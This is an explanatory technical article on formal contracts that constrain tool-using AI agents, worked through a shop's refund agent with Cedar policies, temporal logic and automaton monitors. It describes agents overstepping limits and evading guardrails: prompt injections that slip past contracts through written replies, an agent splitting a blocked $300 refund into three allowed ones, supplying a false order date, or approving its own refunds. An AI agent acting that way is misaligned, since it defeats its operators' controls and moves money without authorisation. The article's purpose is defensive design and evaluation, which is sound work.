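# Formal Contracts for the Behaviour of Tool-Using AI Agents

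## What is a trajectory contract, and when is it partial?

A trajectory contract is a formal statement of what an AI agent must do, must not do and may do while it works on a task. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to do things like search a database, move money or send messages. The contract sets limits that a program can check, and the agent chooses its own steps within them. Researchers took the idea from contract-based design, a branch of engineering that attaches such statements to the components of software-controlled machines. Other names for it include "behavior contract", used in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a methodology for companies that deploy agents, and "agent contract", used in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026).

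OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, partly because the model had trouble with limits of this kind, falling short on "staying within scope and authorisation" (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, 2026). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released nearly two months later (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

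### The agent loop and its trace

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the task and what has happened so far, then writes a tool call, which gives a tool's name and arguments. Software outside the model executes the call and returns a result. The model reads the result and writes the next call, and the loop repeats until the model completes the task or stops without completing it.

Xiao and colleagues attach their contracts to the tool call because a model's reasoning affects the outside world only through the calls it issues. An improper refund, for example, moves no money until the call executes. The argument works well for payments but is weaker when the harm can come from what the agent writes. When they replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions inside emails and search results, 82% of the attacks that got past the contracts involved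 no malicious tool call. Some only diverted the agent from its task, and others achieved their goal through the agent's written reply.

An event is anything that crosses the boundary between the model and its surroundings: an input, a tool call, a result, or text that the model writes. The trace is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls, with their arguments and results. In the version that Xiao and colleagues use, a result has no position of its own in the trace but is stored as a field in the record of the call that produced it. "Next" in a rule therefore means the agent's next action, not the arrival of a tool's result. A prefix is the part of the trace that exists so far, and it is the only part available while the agent is still running.

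A program checks a trace using yes-or-no tests called predicates. A predicate might test whether the current call is to the refund tool, whether the amount is at most $42, or whether the result contains the word "granted". It may also use the state of the run, such as the number of calls so far or the identity of the caller. Xiao and colleagues require every predicate to be deterministic, so that the same record always gets the same answer and no second language model takes part in the check.

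Many sensible rules can't meet that requirement because they have no such test. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) instead presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses language models to judge recorded traces against them. One rule it extracted for an airline agent forbade subjective comments, and AgentPex flagged the agent for telling a customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense". Pattern matching would not reliably catch that. But a language model may judge the same trace differently on another run, which is awkward if the verdict determines whether a payment goes through.

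### The refund agent

Take an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It has five tools. With `lookup_order` it retrieves an order, and with `check_policy` the shop's rules on refunds. `get_approval` puts the case to a supervisor and returns "granted" or "denied", `refund` pays the money back, and `send_email` writes to the customer. The shop has two requirements:

1. No refund comes before approval.
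2. An email eventually follows every refund.

Neither requirement fits into a tool's schema, which describes the tool's arguments and their format. *Contract2Tool* (2026) likewise distinguishes a schema, which describes how to call a tool, from a contract, which describes when to call it, and notes that an agent that knows the schema may still call the tool too early. For example, a refund of $30 on order 17 is a well-formed call at every point of the run, including points where the shop would not want it issued.

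Here are three traces, with the arguments left out:

```
A   lookup_order, check_policy, get_approval (granted), refund, send_email
B   lookup_order, refund, get_approval (granted), send_email
C   lookup_order, check_policy, get_approval (granted), refund
```

Trace A meets both requirements. Trace B breaks the prohibition at its second call. The supervisor grants approval a moment later, and this changes nothing, because no continuation of "lookup_order, refund" can put the approval first. In trace C every single call is in order, and the run still fails, because the customer never hears about the refund. Right after the refund the email was merely outstanding, and the agent could have sent it at any later step. Only the end of the run turned the omission into a breach. Xiao and colleagues treat a missing confirmation in just this way: their monitor keeps the contract open while the confirmation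 is due and marks it as failed if the session ends without one. (Logicians call the approval rule a safety property and the email rule a liveness property, a difference that governs what a monitor can enforce.)

Let Σ be the set of all possible action records and Σ* the set of all finite sequences of them, that is, all possible traces. A contract is a subset K of Σ*, and a trace satisfies the contract if it belongs to K. Let K₁ be the set of traces that respect the approval rule and K₂ the set of traces that respect the email rule. The shop's contract is the intersection K₁ ∩ K₂. Trace A lies in both sets, B only in K₂, and C only in K₁. Adding a requirement can only shrink the intersection or leave it unchanged. A prefix is beyond repair if no extension of it belongs to K.

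A contract can also range over states instead of traces. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) defines a contract by a predicate on the system's state, and any state that fails the predicate is a breach. The approval rule can be written this way if the state includes a record of approvals, since "refunded and never approved" is then a bad state. The email rule is harder to write because trace A passes through "refunded and not yet emailed", so that state has to be legal. The predicate can catch trace C only if the state also shows that the run is over. A state predicate therefore needs the relevant history to be recorded in the state, whereas a trace already includes it.

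Practical formats add other parts to this core. The behavior contract in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* has five parts: the context and preconditions (such as the caller's authority), the requests it applies to, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for grading a trajectory, and an "operating envelope". The envelope sets limits on time, cost and tool calls, as well as absolute security prohibitions.

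### Forbidden, obligatory, permitted

A contract can forbid, require or permit an action. Sharma and colleagues sort the rules in an agent's instructions in the same way, by what they explicitly forbid, require or allow. A prohibition rules out traces in which the action occurs (or occurs at the wrong time), an obligation rules out traces in which it is missing, and a permission rules out none.

A contract's silence about an action is a poor substitute for explicit permission. Neither of the shop's requirements covers looking up other customers' orders, so a trace in which the agent browses a stranger's purchases and then handles the refund properly belongs to K. Nobody at the shop authorized this; they just didn't think of it. An explicit clause allowing the agent to look up any order of the customer who wrote in would show that someone had considered that action and authorized it.

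The difference between not addressing an action and explicitly permitting it matters once the contract changes. Suppose the shop later bans access to orders more than a year old. If the old contract didn't address looking up orders, the ban applies without conflict. But if it permitted looking up any of the customer's orders, the ban contradicts that permission, and someone has to decide which clause takes priority.

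The difference between permitting an action and not mentioning it also depends on the contract's default. Under the definition above, the contract accepts whatever no rule excludes. Many security systems instead block whatever no rule allows. With that default, the contract would stop the refund agent at its first step unless it explicitly permitted `lookup_order`. So the same text yields two very different contracts, and the text alone does not settle which one the author meant. A set of traces does not preserve the difference either, because it records which traces are acceptable, but not whether the rules explicitly allow them or just don't exclude them.

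AgentPex holds the agent only to rules that the source text states directly. Sharma and colleagues instruct the model that extracts the rules to infer nothing further and to return an empty set if it finds no explicit rule. This seems right for grading past conduct, since the agent isn't blamed for breaking rules that nobody wrote, but it would be rather permissive for a gate in front of a payment system.

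### Partial contracts and open-ended tasks

A contract is partial if it fixes some features of a trace and accepts many different ways of doing the task. If we count only runs of exactly five calls, ignore the arguments, and assume that the supervisor grants every request, five tools give 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. Of these, 1,166 satisfy both requirements of the refund contract, whereas a script, meaning a specification that prescribes the steps themselves, would accept only one. In 142 of the 1,166, the agent pays at least one refund, with an approval somewhere before the first refund and an email somewhere after the last.

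The other 1,024 accepted sequences contain no refund. In one of them, the agent looks up an order five times and stops. Even an agent that does nothing satisfies this contract, so we need to measure task completion separately from compliance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, combines the two in the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly while its trace satisfies the required property.

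Once arguments are included, the count has no upper limit, because order numbers, amounts and email wording range over unbounded sets, which makes Σ itself infinite. A task is open-ended when whoever writes the contract cannot list in advance the routes the agent might take, the data it will meet or, in some cases, even the tools. For example, a customer with three orders writes that "the second parcel" arrived broken, so the agent has to look at all three and perhaps write back to ask which one she means. The operator may also connect a store-credit tool when the contract is already a month old. Dantas and colleagues define a plan as a finite sequence of actions and also describe plans as possibly open-ended. The two descriptions are consistent, because every run ends even when nobody can list all the possible runs.

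Predicates make such a collection manageable. The refund contract needs three: the supervisor has granted approval, this call is a refund, and this call is an email. Whatever the agent does, their truth values form one of at most 2³ = 8 patterns, and the contract only has to deal with those patterns. An order number that the author never saw therefore causes no difficulty. Formally, neither does an unknown tool. For a call to the new store-credit tool, both predicates about the current call are false, so the call passes. Whether it should pass is the problem of silence again, and here a wrong answer could cost money.

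A contract can be partial by design or by accident. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* makes it partial by design, defining the acceptable outcomes as a class that includes valid resolutions, qualified abstentions and escalations to someone else. Any outcome in the class satisfies the contract, so a refund agent could decline with a reason, or hand an odd case to a human, without violating it. Microsoft's AgentPex page lists partial specification among the problems to solve, because intended behaviour is often only partly written down. The refund contract may have an accidental gap of this kind. Trace A includes a call to `check_policy`, but neither requirement makes that call mandatory. The contract accepts the same traces whether the shop trusts its supervisors to know the policy or whoever wrote the contract forgot to include the check.

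### Prompts, final checks and fixed workflows

The shop could skip the contract and write both requirements into the agent's instructions. *Contractual Skills* (2026) proposes a design for instruction files that an agent loads before a task. It notes that although such a file can state that a discount approval needs human confirmation, the software that connects the agent to the tool must still enforce the policy.

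Xiao and colleagues compared putting a procedure in the prompt with enforcing it as a contract. They used SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an explicit procedure permits some requests and forbids others, and tested 40 tasks in each of seven domains. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, forbidden requests failed to go through 94% of the time with the prompt and 98% with the contract. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 45% and 98%. The Flash results hardly support using contracts, at least on this measure, but the Flash-Lite results do, because the strength of the limit no longer depends on which model the agent uses. Both models are well behind the frontier of late 2026, and newer ones may follow written procedures more faithfully. Xiao and colleagues also compiled the contracts from the benchmark's own procedures, so the 98% is evidence that enforcement works when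 the rules are right, but not of how often they would be right.

An agent can break the procedure and still pass a check on the final result. Traces A and B both end with the money returned, an approval on file and the customer informed, so a test that looks only at the shop's database afterwards passes both. τ²-bench, a widely used benchmark of customer-service agents, grades in roughly this way, by the final state of the database and the agent's final message. Such checks are still worth keeping, because they catch an agent that does nothing, and they catch a refund of the wrong amount, which the two requirements allow.

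A fixed workflow errs in the opposite direction. Besides extracting rules, AgentPex generates a "predicted plan" for each request. Sharma and colleagues describe a customer who had seven flight reservations and wanted the duplicates cancelled. The plan was to fetch her details, fetch each of the seven reservations, cancel two, then fetch everything again and calculate the total refund. The agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cancelled the right two but skipped the second round of fetching, which AgentPex recorded as a deviation. Sharma and colleagues defend the verdict, arguing that tool calls can fail silently and that an agent that does not check the result may report a success that did not happen.

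That is a good reason to require re-checking after a cancellation, but not to require the rest of the plan. An agent that found the duplicates from a single list of flight dates would also deviate from the plan, but harmlessly. If re-checking matters, the airline can add one line requiring a fresh lookup after every cancellation and let the agent find the duplicates by any method.

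## What can a rule about a single action say?

The simplest trajectory contracts consist of rules that judge each proposed tool call separately. Computer security has long used such rules, called access control, to decide, for example, which users may open which files. With an agent, software between the model and its tools checks each call against the rules and either passes it on or refuses it. The rules define a set A of allowed calls and accept every trace made up only of those calls, so K = A* in the notation above. The rule writer chooses A but cannot restrict the order or number of allowed calls.

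### Who acts, with which tool, on what

Cedar is an open-source language for such rules, developed at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud company. As Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe it, a rule has an effect (permit or forbid), a scope and optional conditions. The scope covers the principal (who makes the call), the action (here, which tool) and the resource it acts on. Conditions can also use the context, a record of further facts such as the call's arguments. A policy for the refund agent might look like this:

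```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action in [Action::"lookup_order", Action::"check_policy",
             Action::"get_approval", Action::"send_email"],
  resource
);

permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.input.order_date.offset(duration("90d"))
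    < context.system.now
};
```

Cedar allows a call if at least one permit and no forbid matches it. A $30 refund on last week's order passes. A $300 refund fails because no permit covers it, and a $30 refund on a six-month-old order fails because the forbid overrides the permit. A call to the new store-credit tool also fails, since Cedar denies by default. This is the safer way to handle calls that no rule covers, but customers can't get store credit until someone updates the policy.

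Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, object that flat rule lists settle conflicts by evaluation order or by a priority number. In Cedar, though, a forbid overrides any permit regardless of order, so policy writers have to write any exception to a forbid into the forbid itself.

Cedar ignores a rule whose evaluation fails, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Ignoring a permit rule is harmless, because the call only loses a reason to pass. But if a refund call arrives without an order date, Cedar ignores the 90-day ban and the $30 refund goes through. Cedar's optional validator can catch this in advance by comparing the rules with a schema and rejecting any rule that reads an optional field without first testing that the field exists.

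Another weakness of the order date is that the model writes it. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* distinguishes facts in the caller's login token, which the model can't alter, from tool arguments, which come from the model. The cap on the amount still works, even though the model writes the amount, because the refund tool pays exactly what is in the call. But the date is only a claim, so an agent that supplies a wrong date can get past the ban and still issue the refund. AWS's example of a 90-day rule also reads the date from the tool's arguments. It would be safer for the surrounding software to look up the date and add it to the context.

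Rego, the language of the open-source Open Policy Agent, leaves more to the policy author. It has no built-in "allow" or "deny", so the author defines both, along with the default and which decision prevails in a conflict. Rego can also search through data in ways that Cedar can't, but this expressiveness means that no program can decide in general whether two policies in such a language are equivalent. Cutler and colleagues, most of them at AWS, found Cedar 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on examples with nested groups, which Cedar handles natively and Rego has to compute. Even so, Rego's median time in their document-sharing example never exceeded 0.7 milliseconds, which hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for its model.

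### What happens after a rule matches

Cedar only returns a verdict. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, present a rule language, AgentSpec, that also specifies the response. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event: the agent is about to take some action, the state of its environment has changed, or it is about to finish. The check is a list of predicates, all of which must be true. The enforcement consists of one or more of four actions:

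- `stop` ends the run.
- `user_inspection` asks the user whether to proceed.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the rule's author chose in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it is about to break and has it plan a correction.

In AgentSpec's first example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. Self-examination is probably the weakest of the four enforcement options against an attacker, because it returns the decision to the model that proposed the bad call. Unlike Cedar, AgentSpec allows an action that matches no rule.

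*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps Cedar's defaults and adds a choice of responses to a blocked call. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only to "alice". Progent applies forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. It can then end the run, ask the user or, by default, return an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to try something else. The error message lets the agent continue the task, but the agent may find an unwelcome alternative. If the refund agent learns that $300 exceeds the cap, it might pay three refunds of $100, each of which the rules allow.

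A language model writes Progent's policy for each task and proposes updates as results come in. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true, compares each update with the current policy. Updates that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any that would allow a new call need approval.

### Experiments with per-call rules

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a coding agent, a household robot and a self-driving system. They gave the coding agent 750 risky instructions from a benchmark called RedCode-Exec, 30 in each of 25 categories, and wrote one rule per category. Their results add up to 422 cases in which the agent tried to run a program, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. They report a rate of over 90%, which matches their results if we leave out two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the relevant flaw.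 Most of the remaining misses came from side-channel vulnerabilities, where the rules flagged only 3 programs out of 25. Wang and colleagues themselves then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them, about one in six, through as harmless.

Without rules, the robot carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, up to 79% of the time for breakage. With 12 rules, it carried out none, but it also completed fewer safe tasks (54.26%, down from 58.62%). The self-driving system complied with traffic law in all eight test scenarios.

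These results are good evidence that the language can express such rules and that the software applies them. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen risks, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmarks' own risk descriptions, and AgentSpec would by default allow an action that nobody foresaw. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from a sample of the cases. Its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code, but one of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a houseplant.

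Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the benchmark of hidden instructions. With GPT-4o as both agent and policy writer, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time, down from 39.9%. On ASB, a similar benchmark with ten scenarios, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as before on both benchmarks. In these runs, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every expansion of the policy, which is the least careful setting. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the person had few of them to review.

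The improvement is partly due to how vulnerable GPT-4o is to such attacks. Against Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, only 6.8% of them succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. Both models are now old, so the absolute gain on current models may be even smaller.

Progent does not stop attacks that work through the agent's text, a gap that Xiao and colleagues also found in their contracts. It also misses attacks that use only permitted calls, such as steering the agent towards the attacker's product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that a malicious tool result may lead the updater to loosen the policy. The solver would reveal that the policy had been loosened, but someone would still have to reject the change.

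### What commercial platforms can see

AWS made per-call rules generally available in March 2026 as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its agent platform (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools intercepts each request and checks it against rules written in Cedar. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, conditions can refer to the tool's parameters and to the caller's OAuth token, a credential that carries facts about who the caller is. AWS also publishes a sample rule, much like the one above, that lets a named refund agent pay less than $500. The policy does not cover calls that bypass the gateway.

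The current AWS documentation, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, also covers Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar with conditions on what happened earlier in the session. For example, a rule can require an approval before a transfer, limit the number of calls or keep a running total under a budget. Rules can also use a score from a content filter. InfoQ (2026) reported on Dogwood in August and noted that the constraints teams want tend to concern sequences. AWS added this second language soon after the first, which suggests that its customers were running into the limits of Cedar.

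Joshi and colleagues name Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and Cisco's Secure Access gateway as other products that enforce policy where the agent acts. They complain that languages like Cedar and Rego can't attach a duty to a permission, such as notifying a security officer after installing software.

### Approved earlier in this run

The Cedar policy above lets the agent pay $30 on order 17 without approval, and no condition on the contents of the call can fix that. Traces A and B contain the same refund call, from the same agent and with the same arguments, but the shop wants it to pass in A and fail in B. Standard Cedar policies, as AWS puts it, "are stateless and consider only the current request", so both calls get the same decision.

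The problem affects every contract of the form A*. Deleting any call from an accepted trace leaves only allowed calls, so the contract accepts the shorter trace too. Since trace A has to pass, trace A without the approval also passes, as does trace C, which is trace A without the email. A per-call rule can therefore prevent every unapproved refund only by banning refunds. Such a ban still allows most of the acceptable five-call sequences counted earlier, but none in which a customer gets money back. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) makes the same point about refunds within an authorized limit, which access control allows even when a manager should have stepped in.

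The common workaround is to keep the memory outside the rule. When `get_approval` returns "granted", the software around the agent sets a flag and includes it in the context of every later call. The refund rule then needs one more condition:

```
when { context.input.amount <= 100 && context.approved };
```

Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, a developer's walkthrough, passes the number of calls so far to Cedar in the same way. The flag has to come from the software, not from the tool's arguments, because otherwise the model could approve its own refunds.

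This works well with one flag, but a yes-or-no flag doesn't record which order the supervisor approved, so approval for order 17 also unlocks order 18. Someone has to decide whether a refund uses up the approval and whether a change to the order cancels it. Suppose the shop also wants at most three refunds per run, totaling less than $500, and no outside emails once the agent has read card details. The software now has to track four values. With five tools, the programmers must decide in 20 cases whether a call to a given tool changes a given value, and each new tool adds four more. If the agent issues two refunds at once, the software may check both against the old total before it has counted either.

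All this logic is in ordinary program code, which Cedar can't analyze. It can prove that no refund passes while `approved` is false, but not that the flag becomes true only after a supervisor approves the refund. AgentSpec has a similar trade-off. Its predicates are Python functions that can read the run so far, so one could search for the approval, but that would hide the most important part of the contract inside a function.

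The email rule is harder still, because trace C has no further call to check. A flag can record that an email is due, but Cedar does nothing until the next request arrives. AgentSpec could use `invoke_action` to send the missing email when the agent tries to finish.

### The case for stopping here

Many operators could still reasonably stop at per-call rules. The rules are quick to check. AgentSpec's checks took one to three milliseconds on average, in runs of about 10 to 25 seconds. They are also short enough for someone outside the engineering team to read, though they can be misread. In one of AWS's examples, an exception bars bulk discounts on limited-edition products, and an editor adds "and the quantity exceeds 200" to it. This narrows the exception and so loosens the rule, although it looks like a tightening. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now gets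 the discount.

The stronger argument is that software can find such mistakes. Cedar translates policies into formulas for an SMT solver, and Cutler and colleagues designed the translation so that the solver always reaches an answer and raises no false alarms. The solver can check whether two versions of a policy allow the same calls and, if they don't, produce a call that only one allows. In tests on three applications, this took 75 milliseconds on average. AWS uses the same kind of analysis to find rules that cancel others, such as a forbid on all gold customers' refunds under $500 that cancels a permit for their refunds under $100.

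The shop could also move the memory into its tools. `get_approval` could return a single-use code tied to one order and one amount, and `refund` could require that code before paying. The policy would then need no flag for approvals, and a mistake in the policy couldn't cause an unapproved refund. This is probably the better design for an operator that controls its own tools and has only a few such conditions. It doesn't help with tools that belong to someone else, and it is awkward for limits that span several tools, such as a ban on contacting outsiders once the agent has read confidential data.

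## How does temporal logic state what must come before, after or never?

Instead of leaving the order of calls to hand-written flags, a rule can state the order itself if its language has operators for "before" and "later". Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for describing concurrent programs, has such operators. In LTL, each of the shop's two requirements takes one line:

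```
¬refund W granted        no refund comes before approval
G(refund → F email)      an email eventually follows every refund
```

A program can turn these lines into a monitor, so nobody has to decide by hand which call changes which flag.

### The operators

A formula combines predicates using the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if-then), and temporal operators that refer to other calls in the trace. In the shop's contract, the predicates `refund` and `email` are true of calls to those tools, and `granted` is true of a `get_approval` call that returned "granted". A formula is true or false at each call, and a trace satisfies it if it is true at the first call.

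| Operator | When it is true at a call |
|---|---|
| X φ (next) | There is a next call, and φ is true there. |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true at this call or a later one. |
| G φ (always) | φ is true at this call and every later one. |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true at this call or a later one, and φ is true at every call from this one until then. |
| φ W ψ (weak until) | Either φ U ψ or G φ is true. |

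X and U are enough to define the others. For example, F φ is "true U φ", and G φ is ¬F ¬φ.

The choice between U and W matters for the approval rule. The formula `¬refund U granted` forbids refunds before approval, but it also requires that approval eventually arrive. If the supervisor denies the request, the run fails even if the agent issues no refund and tells the customer about the denial. Xiao and colleagues give an example of a refund contract with this extra requirement. With W, a run without approval is acceptable as long as it contains no refund, which is what the shop wants.

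In the email rule, F covers only the steps from each refund onward, so an email at the start of the run doesn't count. But a single email after the last refund satisfies the rule for every refund in the run.

Some requirements are easier to state by looking back. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) uses a dialect of the logic with past operators, which mirror the future ones:

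- Y φ (yesterday): there is a previous call, and φ is true there.
- O φ (once): φ is true at this call or an earlier one.
- H φ (historically): φ is true at this call and every earlier one.
- φ S ψ (since): ψ is true at this call or an earlier one, and φ has been true at every call after that, including this one.

With these operators, the approval rule becomes `G(refund → O granted)`, which accepts the same traces as the version with W. `O granted` is false until the first approval and true from then on, like the `approved` flag that the shop's programmers had to maintain for Cedar. But the formula itself defines when `O granted` becomes true, so software can analyze that part of the rule too.

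A formula that looks only at the past can also take less computation to turn into a monitor. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020) show in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that past operators alone can express everything that future operators can, and that translating the formula into an automaton (the usual form of a monitor) takes exponentially less computation. Converting a past formula into a future one takes a lot of computation, so people get the benefit only if they write the rule about the past from the start.

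### Why runs that end need their own semantics

Pnueli's LTL describes runs that never end, so it suits an operating system better than an agent handling a refund, whose run ends. De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, observed that AI researchers often applied LTL to finite runs with little discussion of what this changes. The finite version, LTLf, has the same syntax, but some formulas have quite different meanings.

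The formula `G F email` means "always eventually an email". On an infinite run, it requires the agent to keep sending emails forever. On a finite run, it requires only that the last call be an email, because every call needs an email at or after it and nothing comes after the last call. `F G email` means the same thing on a finite run, but on an infinite run it requires every call from some point on to be an email. An engineer who copies "always eventually check the queue" from a server's specification would therefore get a rule about only the agent's final step. The shop's email rule doesn't have this problem because its F applies only after a refund.

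The next operator also changes at the end of the run. The last call has no successor, so X φ is false there for every φ. Suppose the shop bans two refunds in a row and writes `G(refund → X ¬refund)`. This rule rejects every run that ends with a refund, because it requires another call. The shop needs a "weak next", N φ, which is true if φ is true at the next call or if there is no next call. `G(refund → N ¬refund)` bans consecutive refunds and nothing else. (Rules about the very next call are brittle in another way, since a harmless extra step can break them.)

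Writing rules directly in LTLf is simpler than adapting the infinite logic to finished runs. The infinite logic can treat a finished run as if it continued forever with empty steps, but a rule like "every call names the customer who wrote in" then fails, because an empty step contains no customer's name. De Giacomo and Vardi fix this in a proof by adding a marker that is true only during the real run and rewriting each temporal operator to take account of it.

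The shop still has to decide when a run ends. If the agent refunds a customer in the evening and emails her the next morning, the run satisfies the email rule only if both calls belong to the same trace. An operator that starts a new trace for every session would record a violation, even though the customer got the email.

### Recurring patterns

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999), in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, suspected that engineers use only a small part of what such logics can express. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, covering things like communication protocols, avionics and databases, and found that 92% fit one of eight patterns. Four of these patterns cover most of what the shop needs:

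| Pattern | Formula | Requirement for the agent | Number in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | G ¬(refund ∧ over_100) | Never refund more than $100 at once. | 85 |
| Precedence | ¬refund W granted | No refund comes before approval. | 26 |
| Response | G(refund → F email) | An email follows every refund. | 245 |
| Bounded existence | G(refund → N G ¬refund) | Make at most one refund. | 1 |

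Another 119 specifications require something to be true throughout, the opposite of absence. The per-call contracts of the previous section also fit this pattern, since they amount to `G allowed`, where `allowed` tests only the current call. They can't express response, which is by far the most common pattern.

The survey is a weak guide to how often agents need each pattern, though. It dates from the 1990s, and 304 of its 555 specifications came from Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators or their students, although the three most common patterns ranked the same in the rest of the sample. Company policies often require checking one thing before doing another, so precedence probably makes up a larger share of specifications for agents than the 26 out of 555 in the survey.

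A pattern can also apply to only part of a run. The shop wants the agent to send no outside emails once it has read card details. This is an absence rule that starts at a particular event, written as `G(card_read → G ¬email)`. Dwyer and colleagues call the part of the run where a pattern applies its scope. About 80% of the specifications they collected applied to the whole run.

The precedence formula is weaker than it may look. Dwyer and colleagues warn that precedence doesn't match occurrences one to one, so a single approval unlocks any number of refunds. If the shop wants each approval to cover only one refund, it can write:

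```
G(refund → Y(¬refund S granted))
```

Each refund must follow an approval, with no other refund in between, so a second refund after the same approval now fails. The formula still doesn't check whether the approval was for the same order, which requires a way to compare data across calls. It also rejects an agent that collects two approvals and then pays both refunds. To accept that, a monitor would have to count unused approvals, and no LTLf formula can express a count without an upper limit. Xiao and colleagues keep counts outside the formula, in the session state, and use predicates to compare them with fixed limits.

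Bounded existence needs similar care. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, on the Specification Patterns website that Dwyer and colleagues set up, gives this formula for "at most twice", here with `refund` filled in:

```
¬refund W (refund W (¬refund W (refund W G ¬refund)))
```

It counts the number of times that `refund` becomes true. This makes sense for an elevator, which stays at a floor for a while and should count as having arrived once. But three refund calls in a row also count as one, so the formula would let an agent pay out many times. A version that counts individual calls is:

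```
¬F(refund ∧ X F(refund ∧ X F refund))
```

This forbids a third refund. Each increase in the limit adds another level of nesting, so for a limit of three refunds it is easier to keep a counter and write `G(refund_count ≤ 3)`.

### The refund contract as an automaton

A monitor for these formulas can be a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a finite number of states, one of which is the starting state, and a table that gives the next state for each state and input. Some states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a trace if it is in one of them after the last call. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

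For the refund contract, the input at each call is the truth values of `granted`, `refund` and `email`. Each call goes to one tool, so at most one of the three is true, and only four of the eight combinations can occur. "Other" in the table below covers calls to `lookup_order` and `check_policy`, and calls to `get_approval` that returned "denied".

| State | granted | refund | email | other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
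| not approved | approved, nothing owed | violated | not approved | not approved |
| approved, nothing owed | approved, nothing owed | approved, email owed | approved, nothing owed | approved, nothing owed |
| approved, email owed | approved, email owed | approved, email owed | approved, nothing owed | approved, email owed |
| violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |

The automaton starts in "not approved". That state and "approved, nothing owed" are accepting, and the other two are not.

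One way to get this table is to build an automaton for each rule and run both at once. The approval rule needs three states (not approved, approved, violated), and the email rule needs two (nothing owed, email owed), which makes six combinations. Two of these contain a violation of the approval rule, and they merge into one state because no later step can undo the violation. The table omits "not approved, email owed" because no trace reaches it. A refund before approval goes straight to "violated".

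Counting with the automaton also confirms the earlier total of 1,166 acceptable five-call sequences, of which 243 end in the state "not approved" and 923 in "approved, nothing owed". Of the rest, 518 end with an email owed, and 1,441 contain an unapproved refund.

An automaton with four states is easy to check by eye, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, and making the automaton deterministic can add another exponential. Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula is also hard in general. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) gives the complexity as PSPACE-complete, falling to NP-complete if the traces have a maximum length. Most agents have a limit on their number of calls, so the NP-complete case often applies, but even then no known method is fast on every formula.

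Some finite automata have no equivalent LTLf formula. For example, De Giacomo and Vardi note that LTLf cannot require a trace to have an even length. It also cannot express a shop's rule that an auditor must review every third refund, because the rule depends on the number of refunds modulo three. De Giacomo and Vardi therefore propose LDLf, which adds regular expressions to LTLf and can describe everything that a finite automaton can. Checking whether an LDLf formula is satisfiable is still PSPACE-complete. For agents, a predicate that reads a counter is probably simpler.

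### Four verdicts on an unfinished run

While the agent is still working, it isn't enough to ask whether the trace so far satisfies the contract, because later calls may change the answer. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, use four verdicts:

- *Permanently satisfied*: the prefix satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
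- *Currently satisfied*: the prefix satisfies the formula, but some continuation violates it.
- *Currently violated*: the prefix violates the formula, but some continuation satisfies it.
- *Permanently violated*: the prefix violates the formula, and so does every continuation.

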